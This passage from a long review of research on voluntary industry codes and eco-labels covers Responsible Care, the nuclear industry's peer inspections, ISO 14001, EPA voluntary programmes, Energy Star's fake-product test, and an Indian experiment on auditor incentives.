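Gamper-Rabindran and Finger doubt that either model settles the question. The first does not correct for self-selection, so slow improvement might be a reason companies joined rather than a result of joining. The second depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, which makes its estimate imprecise. King and Lenox also had to work out plants' earlier sizes from a production figure that companies report unreliably. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter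 0.8, 8 or 80.

When King and Lenox compared the years before and after Responsible Care began, they found that non-members had started to improve faster, while members improved at about the same pace as before. They suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's benefit, because non-members would have benefited too. But anything else that pushed non-members to clean up in the 1990s would produce the same pattern.

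Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed self-selection with instrumental variables, such as the circumstances of a company's other plants. Their published analysis covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the difference equals more than three years of reductions. Pollution intensity, which adjusts for production, was 15.1% higher.

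The size of this effect is uncertain. In an earlier version of the analysis, with fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found increases of 7 to 9% in air pollution intensity under some assumptions and no significant difference under others. In that version, a small group of plants cut their pollution intensity because of the programme, but a much larger group increased it. Neither version showed that membership reduced pollution on average.

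A code on pollution prevention could increase pollution through moral hazard, since companies may have taken less care once membership shielded them from campaigners and lawsuits. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also cite research by Givel, who used confidential industry documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. That would explain why emissions did not fall, but they would rise only if companies also relaxed their efforts.

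### Accidents

The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies, also from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at its members' plants by 69.3%. After correcting for self-selection, they estimated that these plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme and had 1.32 with it. Without that correction, members' plants look more dangerous, with 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year against 1.12 at other plants. The estimated reduction was 85.9% for accidents that involved fires, explosions, leaks or breaches of rules related to the programme's codes. The effect on fatal accidents was too small to distinguish from chance.

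The correction uses the share of a company's toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants. US law requires strict controls on these pollutants whether or not a company joins Responsible Care, so the programme's pollution code adds little to the costs of a company that releases a lot of them. Such a company can gain good publicity by joining.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that these controls do not themselves prevent accidents, because they burn or absorb pollutants in waste air before it leaves the plant. Safety work involves measures such as guarding machines and preventing pressure from building up. Different agencies also regulate emissions and workplace safety. Even if the controls reduced workers' exposure to poisons, illnesses from such exposure usually take years to appear and would not count as accidents.

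The estimate of 69.3% should still be read with caution. It is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers usually require. It also implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as other plants. This could be true only if the companies that joined were far more accident-prone than others in ways not recorded in the data.

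Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried matching, which gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the other estimate. Matching would understate the benefit if members had hidden problems, so the two results do not contradict each other. Both suggest that accidents fell, but the size of the drop is very unclear.

The benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, ran a similar model on data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme may have worked only in its early years, or that other companies may have caught up. The earlier result may also have been partly due to the method. When Li and colleagues analysed which companies joined, the share of hazardous air pollutants made no significant difference.

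These studies cover workplace accidents, and most of the recorded harm is to employees. People who live near a plant would also benefit from fewer explosions and leaks, but they gain little when its owner prevents a fatal fall.

### Why accidents might fall when emissions do not

An explosion can wreck a company's own equipment, injure its workers and stop production. The harm from routine toxic releases falls mostly on people who live nearby. Under the private-share model, we would expect a company to work harder at preventing accidents than at reducing emissions, because it bears a larger share of the harm from accidents.

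Finger and Gamper-Rabindran similarly argue that fewer accidents mean lower liability and insurance costs, while cutting toxic releases, some of which are unregulated, need not be profitable. The contrast between damage to the company's own plant and harm to its neighbours is an inference they do not draw themselves, but their estimate of the programme's savings fits it. They estimate that the programme saved between $180 million and $800 million a year, assuming that each accident destroys $26 million of property. That $26 million is probably too high for many of the accidents they counted, since a worker's fatal fall does little damage to a plant.

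They also point out that reducing pollution tends to cost more than preventing accidents, because it usually requires new equipment or a redesigned production process. Managers can prevent many accidents by paying more attention to safety, and workers will usually cooperate because their own lives are at risk.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a voluntary programme can help even when preventing accidents is cheap and profitable, because senior managers overlook safety. They cite the investigation into the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which found that managers had failed to provide adequate oversight. Responsible Care required chief executives to sign a yearly report and answer to their peers, and required plants to audit their own safety. If this explanation is right, a code without outside checks can prompt companies to take safety measures that are already profitable,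 but it can't make them bear a cost for other people's benefit.

The contrast could have other causes. A death at work is hard to conceal, but companies report their own emissions. If membership made them report more thoroughly, recorded pollution would rise even if actual pollution did not. The studies also used different instrumental variables, and the main accident result is close to the threshold of statistical significance, so some of the contrast may be noise.

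The law may also have mattered. The federal safety agency inspects plants and fines them for breaking its rules, and in 1992 it introduced a new standard for preventing chemical accidents. These rules applied to both members and non-members, so they cannot alone explain why members did better. But they might have made the programme's safety advice more valuable than its pollution advice, because following the safety advice helped companies avoid penalties. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that such programmes work best when they complement regulation.

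### What happened to share prices

Barnett and King studied how the industry's reputation changed. They searched newspapers for accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and kept 92 that injured or killed someone and did not coincide with other important news about the company. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they measured how far the share prices of other companies with chemical operations had moved from their expected values after five days. The sample contained 735 companies.

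On average, a company that had an accident lost about 1% of its market value. The losses to other companies in the same line of business changed over time.

| Period | Loss to other companies after an average accident |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

To test whether investors had simply forgotten about Bhopal, Barnett and King added the time since the disaster to their analysis, but it explained little. They also found that other companies suffered less from an accident than they would have before, but only if the accident was at a company that belonged to the programme.

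Non-members benefited from this protection as much as members did, as the theory of shared reputation predicts. The equal benefit also suggests that investors did not treat membership as proof that a company was safer than its rivals.

Barnett and King think better information calmed people. Members gave thousands of tours of their plants, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising and improved its emergency response centre. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he had lost many of his fears after learning about its safety precautions. He still expected accidents, but he valued the company's openness.

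The programme therefore seems to have protected the industry's reputation during a period when researchers found no reduction in emissions attributable to it. Investors may still have been right to worry less if accidents had become rarer, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's results suggest. But share prices reflect what an accident is likely to cost companies, including the risk of new regulation. Prices could recover because politicians had become less likely to act, even if people living near the plants were in as much danger as before.

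### What outside auditors changed

Critics had long complained that nobody outside the industry checked whether members followed the codes. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 members' plants and asked nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced voluntary reviews by industry peers. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information.

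King and Lenox had argued that self-regulation may need well-informed outsiders with the power to impose penalties, a role the government regulator played in the nuclear industry. The chemical association moved partway toward this in 2002, when it announced that members would need third-party certification. The requirement took effect in 2005, and all members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

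Laws and regulations covered 13% of the original Responsible Care programme's activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). The programme did not stop governments from regulating chemical companies, although it may have delayed or weakened some of the rules. Certification had less left to achieve because most of what members had originally promised was already compulsory for non-members too.

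The auditors visited each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. They checked that the company had a management system for setting goals, carrying them out, reviewing the results and making corrections. The company also had to show progress towards better performance, but the standard set no limit on emissions, so a company could earn a certificate while emitting more than a similar company without one. Companies could choose a version that combined the audit with certification under ISO 14001.

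In the published version of the study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Certification had no detectable average effect on emissions, even after they corrected for self-selection. In the 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues had found signs of larger cuts in 2009 and 2010, which might mean that audits take several years to work. But the evidence was weak, and industrial production also swung unusually in those years.

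Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind of comparison for accidents. They used data from 1,136 plants owned by 566 companies, again from 1996 to 2010, and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

The accident result is less conclusive than it sounds, because serious accidents are rare. The 2014 version of the study used a larger sample of 1,460 plants, which had only 150 accidents in 16 years. Members' plants together averaged 3.2 accidents a year in the decade before certification and 3.8 in the six years after it, while the other plants together averaged 5.9 and 6.0. The margin of error around Li and colleagues' main estimate includes both a cut of about half in members' accident rate and a substantial increase.

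Li and colleagues suggest that certification had no effect on accidents because companies already have an interest in preventing them and take precautions whether or not an auditor is watching. If so, certification should be most useful for reducing pollution, where companies have more reason to neglect their promises. Yet the 2019 study found no average effect on pollution either, which suggests that auditors were checking the wrong things or too few of the right ones.

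### Fewer planned inspections

Membership also affected how the government treated companies. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) examines inspections by the federal workplace safety agency. Some of these follow an accident or a complaint, while others are planned in advance. Members received fewer planned inspections than non-members, and the inspections they did receive may have been more lenient.

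Responsible Care members were no less likely to be inspected overall, but they had fewer planned inspections. These are stricter than other kinds, so members faced significantly less scrutiny. Inspections similarly fell for companies that joined the government's 33/50 programme.

This relief can benefit the public if members are safer, because inspectors can then spend more time on dangerous plants elsewhere, but it can do harm if membership is a poor guide to safety. Until 2005 no outside auditor had to confirm that a member deserved lighter treatment, and Li and colleagues found no safety advantage for members between 1995 and 2010. The relief cannot explain why members polluted more in the earlier studies, since a different agency enforces the pollution laws.

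### The industry's own figures

The industry still publishes evidence of the programme's success. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that its members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. Greenhouse gas intensity fell by 14%, energy intensity by 5%, sulphur oxide intensity by 39% and nitrogen oxide intensity by 15%. Nearly 1,200 plants undergo third-party audits. The council's web page now mentions more than 2,000 audits, but the number of audits measures effort rather than results.

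All these figures use a past year as the baseline, so they cannot show how much members would have improved anyway. This matters because King and Lenox found that toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half during a decade in which members did no better than non-members.

Intensity figures can also improve while total pollution gets worse, because they measure emissions relative to output. If a company cuts its emissions per tonne of product by 15% but makes 20% more product, its total emissions rise by 2%.

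The figures are also hard to compare from year to year. The American Chemistry Council's 2024 edition gave a 45% reduction in sulphur oxide emissions, but the 2025 edition gives a 39% reduction in their intensity, so readers cannot tell whether total emissions rose or fell. The 2024 edition also showed that hazardous air pollutants had risen 2% since 2017, while the number of plants reporting them had risen 14%. Pollution per reporting plant therefore fell by roughly a tenth, but it could have fallen only because the additional plants were small.

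Researchers could learn more by following individual plants inside and outside the programme, as the earlier studies did, but they need to know which companies belonged and when. Li and colleagues had no membership records for 2002 to 2004 and report that the council refused to provide them despite repeated phone calls and emails.

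## Which other industry codes changed what companies did?

Responsible Care had no compulsory outside audits for more than fifteen years, and its members faced little risk of punishment, so its poor record on pollution doesn't show whether a better-designed code would work. US nuclear power companies have a much stricter code, with inspections and financial consequences. ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, relies on outside auditors but has few penalties. The government's 33/50 programme and its Climate Challenge agreement with electric utilities did not punish members that did nothing.

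### Nuclear companies that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The industry then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a presidential panel, according to Claims Journal (2010). Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO.

INPO inspects its members' plants with teams that include experienced staff from other nuclear companies, who are hard to fool. Slides by Wallace describe the evaluations as intrusive and based on performance, so a plant should not pass merely because its paperwork is in order. The industry helps develop the standards, but INPO has the final say. It aims for excellence rather than compliance with regulations.

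After an inspection, the inspectors brief the company's chief executive, and INPO gives the plant a numerical grade. Responsible Care also tried to embarrass chief executives in front of their peers, but it relied on companies to report on themselves. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes INPO's success partly to the involvement of chief executives, pressure from the rest of the industry, and insurance rates. INPO keeps its grades confidential, which may make plant staff more candid but also prevents the public from acting on a bad grade.

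The law requires plants to carry insurance. According to a commentary from Northwood University, a worse grade from INPO means a higher premium, and a plant with the worst grade, a 5, has to shut down. Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership all but mandatory.

The companies also insure one another. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all reactors share the cost of any accident damage beyond what the plant's own insurance covers. If 30 companies split that cost equally, the company at fault pays only a thirtieth of it, which weakens its reason to be careful. But each of the other 29 pays the same amount, so they all have reason to make sure it is careful, and INPO gives them a way to do so.

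INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that licenses plants, does its own inspections and can punish plant owners. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls INPO's position unusual, because the industry oversees INPO but has given it ample authority to press individual companies to change. The two work closely enough that INPO wrote part of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after BP's 2010 oil spill, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

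INPO's leaders told that commission that self-regulation had transformed safety and performance at nuclear plants, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports. They were describing their own organisation, though. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) examined breakdowns in safety culture at US plants over the previous two decades, which INPO's inspections had not prevented. The group mainly criticised the NRC's own management, but it also wrote that the agency had successfully required many plant owners to restore a healthy safety culture. The regulator may therefore deserve some of the credit that INPO's leaders claim.

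No US commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, but this is weaker evidence of improved safety than it sounds. If a meltdown happened on average once in every 4,000 years of reactor operation, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one every 40 years. Even if safety never improved, there would be a 37% chance of no meltdown in any given 40 years.

Minor incidents are more common and easier to count, but researchers would still have no comparison group, because every company belongs to INPO. Comparing the years before and after 1979 would not isolate INPO's effect, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators learned from the accident. The grades are confidential, so outsiders also cannot check whether plants improve after a bad one.

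### Certified environmental management

A plant that wants an ISO 14001 certificate must review its environmental practices, carry out a plan for managing them, decide who is responsible for what, and have a way to correct problems. Potoski and Prakash cite estimates that setting up such a system and having an outsider audit it costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant. A company may audit itself and declare that it complies, but the standard's sponsor strongly encourages independent audits.

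Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 US plants that had to follow clean-air rules, of which 151 had ISO 14001 certificates by the end of 2001. During 2000 and 2001, certified plants were in violation of those rules 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. After adjusting for plants' earlier records and for self-selection, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced time in violation by about 25 days a year.

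Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustments. They imply that certified plants would have been in violation about 19% of the time without certificates, much more than uncertified plants. This is possible, because plants that regulators inspected often and plants with middling compliance records were more likely to join. Plants that always or never obeyed the rules were the least likely to join.

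Potoski and Prakash used a plant's earlier emissions as an instrumental variable to correct for self-selection. They assume that earlier emissions had no direct effect on later violations, because US clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures rather than emission quantities. This is debatable, since a plant that pollutes more may have more equipment to maintain and more rules to break. The result does not depend on this assumption alone, but without it the correction relies on assumptions about how unrecorded differences between plants are distributed.

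Critics object mainly that ISO 14001 is an input standard. A company must commit to obeying the law, but it can keep its certificate without showing that its compliance has improved. Any company can join, however bad its record, and multinational companies had a lot of influence over how the standard was written. Potoski and Prakash also note that it appears to have no way to punish members that fall short, although it requires yearly audits.

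Potoski and Prakash suggest two reasons why the standard might work anyway. A management system may help plants notice violations they commit out of ignorance, and an outside auditor may make deliberate violations riskier. They have no direct evidence for either explanation, and they do not claim the standard would still work if the law were weaker.

Outside certification made no detectable difference to emissions under Responsible Care, even though some members combined it with ISO 14001. Both results could be right, because a plant can obey clean-air rules by installing the required equipment and filing its reports on time without polluting any less.

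*Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) compared 138 countries between 1991 and 2005. Where the number of ISO 14001 certificates was 1% higher, sulphur dioxide emissions were about 0.064% lower, other things being equal. At that rate, a country that doubled its certificates would emit about 4% less. The paper found no significant link with water pollution, for which it had data on only 72 countries.

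They had predicted this difference because air pollution is more visible than water pollution and so gets more attention from regulators and campaigners. The private-share model predicts the same. But national totals cannot show whether the certified plants made the cuts. Countries where ISO 14001 spread quickly may also have been tightening their air pollution laws, and an effect on water pollution would have been harder to detect with half as many countries.

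### The dispute over 33/50

Under the 33/50 programme, companies pledged to cut their releases of one or more of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. Total releases and transfers fell by 55% between 1988 and 1995, but researchers still disagree about how much of the fall the programme caused.

New laws could explain part of the fall. Coglianese and Nash point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed or issued rules on almost all of the 17 chemicals between 1988 and 1991. One of the two chemicals covered by the ozone treaty accounted for about a fifth of the total reduction between 1988 and 1996. Some of the recorded fall may also not be real, because a factory can stop reporting a chemical once it uses less than a set amount. Coglianese and Nash cite an estimate that this may account for as much as 40% of the recorded reductions.

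In an early study, Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon credited the programme with a cut of just under 19%. But Vidovic and a different Khanna, Neha, concluded in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (2007) that the decline between 1991 and 1995 was a trend independent of the programme.

Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, used data on 319 manufacturing companies from 1989 to 1995. After allowing for the general trend, they estimated that joining the programme reduced members' releases by more than 45% of their average level in 1990. Between 70% and 85% of the reduction came in 1992, the first full year of the programme.

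This estimate looks high. In the same data, members cut their releases by an average of 50% between 1991 and 1995, and non-members by 34%. The baselines differ slightly, but the estimate implies that members would hardly have improved without the programme, even though non-members improved without it.

Members' earlier record makes this a little more plausible. Between 1988 and 1990 they cut their releases by only 18.5%, compared with 35.5% for non-members, so they may have been slower to improve. But companies that had fallen behind probably had more easy cuts left, and might have caught up anyway.

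Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, examined 2,034 individual plants whose parent companies had all joined. Only some of these plants had made commitments of their own, and they did not cut their releases any more than statistically similar plants without commitments.

That comparison could miss a real effect, because companies may have kept their pledges by cleaning up whichever plants were cheapest to fix, including plants without commitments of their own. In *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Bi and Khanna also used plants' own commitments, but their comparison included plants whose parent companies never joined. They found that participating plants cut their releases significantly faster.

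In *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, Gamper-Rabindran (2006) had no data on individual plants' commitments and counted every plant of a member company as a participant. Vidovic and Khanna describe her results as consistent with their own. She also suggested that companies may have reduced their releases by recycling more waste, although the programme was meant to encourage them to produce less.

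If the programme did work, the pledge may not have been the only reason. Members may also have made cuts because regulators unofficially rewarded them with less scrutiny, an incentive the programme itself did not offer. Allowing for other differences between plants, Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 membership had reduced a plant's chance of inspection by 26% and its chance of facing enforcement action by 44%. Companies that had recently been in trouble with regulators were also more likely to join, but they found no sign that companies joined to attract environmentally minded customers.

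### Early and late joiners

The US Department of Energy and representatives of the electric utilities set up Climate Challenge to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The utilities wanted to prevent a climate law. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) studied the programme from 1995 to 2000 and found that members as a group cut their emissions no more than other utilities did.

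Utilities that joined the programme near the start cut their emissions significantly more than non-members, but those that joined later did not. Delmas and Montes-Sancho call the late joiners' cooperation symbolic. These utilities had invested much less in environmental improvements, and the programme had no way to punish them for it.

Early joiners faced more political pressure in their home states, depended more on regulators, were more visible, and had closer ties to the trade association. Late joiners could free ride on their efforts.

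We cannot be sure that the programme caused the early joiners' cuts. Delmas and Montes-Sancho report that these utilities had begun environmental work before they joined. The political pressure that led them to join could also have led them to cut emissions even without the programme.

German industry made a more explicit bargain in 1995. Its main associations agreed to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2005, and in return the government signalled that it would not introduce an energy tax. With a target like this, the government can at least see when it has grounds to reconsider the tax.

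### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, investigated what makes companies keep their promises to regulate themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act. Companies were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

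Close supervision helped, but explicit threats did not. To explain this, Short and Toffel argue that some companies want to obey the law for its own sake, and that regulators can strengthen or weaken this motive by how they enforce the law. A simpler explanation is that a company under threat will promise whatever makes the threat go away. Either way, a regulator that extracts a promise needs to keep inspecting the company.

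The finding about poor records gives less reason to hope that voluntary codes can reform the worst companies. However, Potoski and Prakash's results for ISO 14001 are weak evidence that bad performers benefit more. They estimated that certification reduced time in violation by 7.7 percentage points across all plants but by only 6.5 points among plants with perfect records, a difference well within the margin of error.

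*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (2016), a study of Ohio's Tox-Minus programme, also suggests that attention from regulators matters. The programme's members cut emissions covered by the Clean Air Act by significantly more than non-members did.

### Comparing the programmes

The table includes Responsible Care twice, because its members needed outside certification only from 2005.

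| Programme | Outside check | Penalty | Threat of law | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Inspections by INPO staff and people from other nuclear companies | Peer pressure, higher premiums, possible shutdown | Strong regulator already in place | No reliable estimate |
| ISO 14001 | Usually independent yearly audits | Little or none | Pollution laws already in place | About 25 fewer days a year in violation of US clean-air rules; small link with lower sulphur dioxide, none with water pollution |
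| 33/50 | None | None | New rules on almost all the chemicals | Disputed, from no effect to a cut of 45% |
| Climate Challenge | Companies' own reports | None | Possible climate law | None overall; early joiners cut more than non-members |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | None required | Expulsion, not used by 2000 | Growing number of laws | No cut in emissions; probably fewer accidents in the early years |
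| Responsible Care from 2005 | Independent certification | Loss of membership possible | Laws already covered most activities | No detectable change in emissions or accidents |

The five programmes in the table are too few to show which features make a code work. Even if an outside check, a penalty and a threat of law are each treated as either present or absent, they can combine in eight ways. The features also tend to occur together. INPO has expert inspectors, financial penalties and a strong regulator, so even if we knew how much safer it had made nuclear plants, we could not tell which of these was responsible.

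The measured effects include fewer days in violation of clean-air rules, fewer accidents and lower emissions. These are also hard to compare, because a code might produce one without the others. Coglianese and Nash note that most research on why companies join these programmes has looked at one programme at a time. Such studies can show which companies join, but not how a different design would have changed their decisions.

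The cases are more useful for testing simple claims. Climate Challenge shows that the prospect of a law does not make every member of a programme act, and Responsible Care shows that adding outside audits does not guarantee measurable improvement. Short and Toffel's conclusion about inspections is better supported than any comparison between rows of the table, because it comes from many plants subject to the same federal law. But regulators choose which plants to watch closely, so even that result may partly reflect differences between the plants.

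Broader reviews give little reason to expect large effects from a typical programme. Environmental Protection (2008) reported that Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies published between 1999 and 2007 and found disappointing results, which Darnall linked partly to weak goals. A review of several programmes in Resources (2007) found no convincing evidence of dramatic environmental improvements. According to the review, voluntary efforts could still play an important role but are hard to recommend where society wants companies to make major changes.

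## Do eco-labels and their auditors deliver what the label promises?

Industry codes rely mainly on regulators or other companies to reward good conduct, while eco-labels rely on buyers. Nobody can tell by looking at a plank whether the logger spared the surrounding forest, just as people often can't tell whether a picture came from a camera or an AI model. A careful logger therefore needs a label that buyers trust so it can charge enough to cover the cost of its care, but a careless logger wants that label too, because it could charge the higher price without bearing the cost.

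Buyers have little reason to trust a label that producers award themselves, so most labels involve two other parties. One owns the standard and decides what it requires, and the other, a certifier, checks whether each producer meets it.

### Where the buyer's money goes

Suppose shoppers pay an extra 100 in total for a batch of furniture because it carries a forest label. The forest owner receives 40 of the 100 and pays the certifier 15. The certifier passes 3 of the 15 to the organisation that owns the standard.

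| Who ends up with the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shop and furniture maker | 60 |
| Certifier | 12 |
| Owner of the standard | 3 |
| Forest owner, after paying the certifier | 25 |

If meeting the standard costs the forest owner 30, the owner loses 5 by joining and stays out, even though shoppers paid more than three times that cost. If it costs 10, the owner joins and gains 15. An owner that already meets the standard keeps the full 25. The owners whose forests would improve least therefore have the most to gain from the label. An owner that already meets the standard is not being dishonest by joining, but the shoppers' 100 changes nothing in its forest unless it would otherwise have let its standards slip.

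The certifier earns its fee each year only if the forest owner comes back, so it has a reason to be lenient. The owner of the standard also has a reason to keep the requirements easy, because it earns more when more goods carry the label. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which runs the best-known label for wood and paper, receives an annual fee from certifiers, who recover it from their clients.

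### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

The US government runs Energy Star, a label for energy-efficient products. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched it in 1992, and the Department of Energy joined in 1996. Labeled products are generally 10% to 25% more efficient than federal law requires. Buyers save on their energy bills, and the public benefits from lower emissions. By 2009 more than 40,000 models had qualified, and for most types of product the government relied on the manufacturer's own figures.

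The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested how easily a dishonest company could get the Energy Star label. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), its investigators created four fake manufacturers, which consisted only of websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the logo before they had any qualified products. The investigators then applied for certification of 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star approved 15, rejected 2 and had not responded about the other 3 when the investigation ended.

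One approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The application went through an automated system, and officials later said that probably nobody had read the description because the efficiency figures were plausible. Another approved product was an "air cleaner", which its maker's website showed as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Officials did question a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20% more efficient than the best one on their list, but approved it after the fake company confirmed the figure by e-mail.

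Only 4 of the 20 products required independent verification. Officials rejected a ventilating fan because the testing institute named in the application had never tested it, and a light bulb because it lacked certification from a designated laboratory. The third, an air cleaner, had to meet a safety standard, but officials only asked the manufacturer whether it did. They never responded about the fourth, a string of decorative lights.

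GAO's test shows that cheating was easy, but not that it was common. The investigators did not examine the checks on products already in shops, and competitors sometimes reported one another's false claims. In January 2010, after a dispute that began with competitors' complaints, the Department of Energy made LG remove the label from some of its refrigerators. Rivals can police a label like this one because they can buy a refrigerator and measure its electricity use, whereas they can't tell from a piece of wood how the logger treated the forest.

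The government had already agreed on stricter rules in 2009. Since January 2011, manufacturers have needed test results from a recognised laboratory and approval from an outside certifier before they can use the Energy Star logo. GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) reports that many manufacturers said they needed the label to sell in many markets, but some were considering using it less because of the cost of certification.

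Better testing can't make up for a weak standard. In 2007 the GAO found that some products qualified for Energy Star because they used little electricity in standby mode, regardless of how much they used when running. In 2010 the EPA's inspector general found that the programme had tried to maximise the number of qualified products at the expense of energy efficiency, even though it is publicly funded and does not depend on fees from labelled goods. To keep the label selective, the agencies agreed to review the standard for a type of home appliance once about 35% of the units shipped qualified.

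Energy Star now recognises more than 20 certifiers and over 500 laboratories. In 2023 certifiers retested more than 1,200 products already on sale, and 74 of them, about 6%, lost the label. According to Energy Star, the government can nominate up to half of the products that a certifier retests, and the certifier picks the rest at random. The failure rate among all labelled products may be lower than 6%, because officials may well nominate the models they suspect.

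Retesting may also improve the products. Light bulbs have failed unusually often, and in 2013 the EPA began to require extra tests of compact fluorescent bulbs. If one bulb failed, the company selling it also had to get other models tested if they came from the same original manufacturer. Energy Star reports that the failure rate then fell meaningfully, though there was no control group.

A government label needs political support, though it doesn't need to please paying clients. The Trump administration tried to end Energy Star in 2025. Congress then gave the programme dedicated funding in a budget the president signed, according to Michigan Public's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026). In March 2026 the administration moved the programme from the EPA to the Department of Energy, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA’s Popular Energy Star Program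 Moved to Energy Department* (2026). Freedman's *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (2026) reports that the two agencies had finalised their plan for the move by September.

### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

Outside certifiers have a conflict of interest, because they may lose the business of any client they fail. Suppose a certifier has 15 equally profitable clients and would lose all of them if it were caught lying. Honestly failing one client would cost it a fifteenth of its business, so lying pays if the chance of getting caught is below one in fifteen, or about 7%. A certifier with only three clients has less to lose, so lying pays if the chance is below one in three. Certifiers have even more reason to lie if other companies prefer lenient ones.

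Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. They ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where certain factories have had to submit a yearly pollution audit since 1996. Under that requirement, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and sent the results to the regulator.

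The rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator ban firms that filed false reports. But the factories, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed their audit fees reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

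The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, so self-selection does not bias the results.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central fund |
| Typical fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
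| Repeat measurements to check the auditor | None expected | A random 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |

In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Engineers from independent colleges checked accuracy by visiting plants unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measuring the same pollutants in the same places. Near the end of the experiment, they also checked a sample of plants under the old system.

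Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. A reading just under the limit lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean.

The new system, in which the researchers assigned and paid the auditors, cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the change came from better incentives and not just from better auditors.

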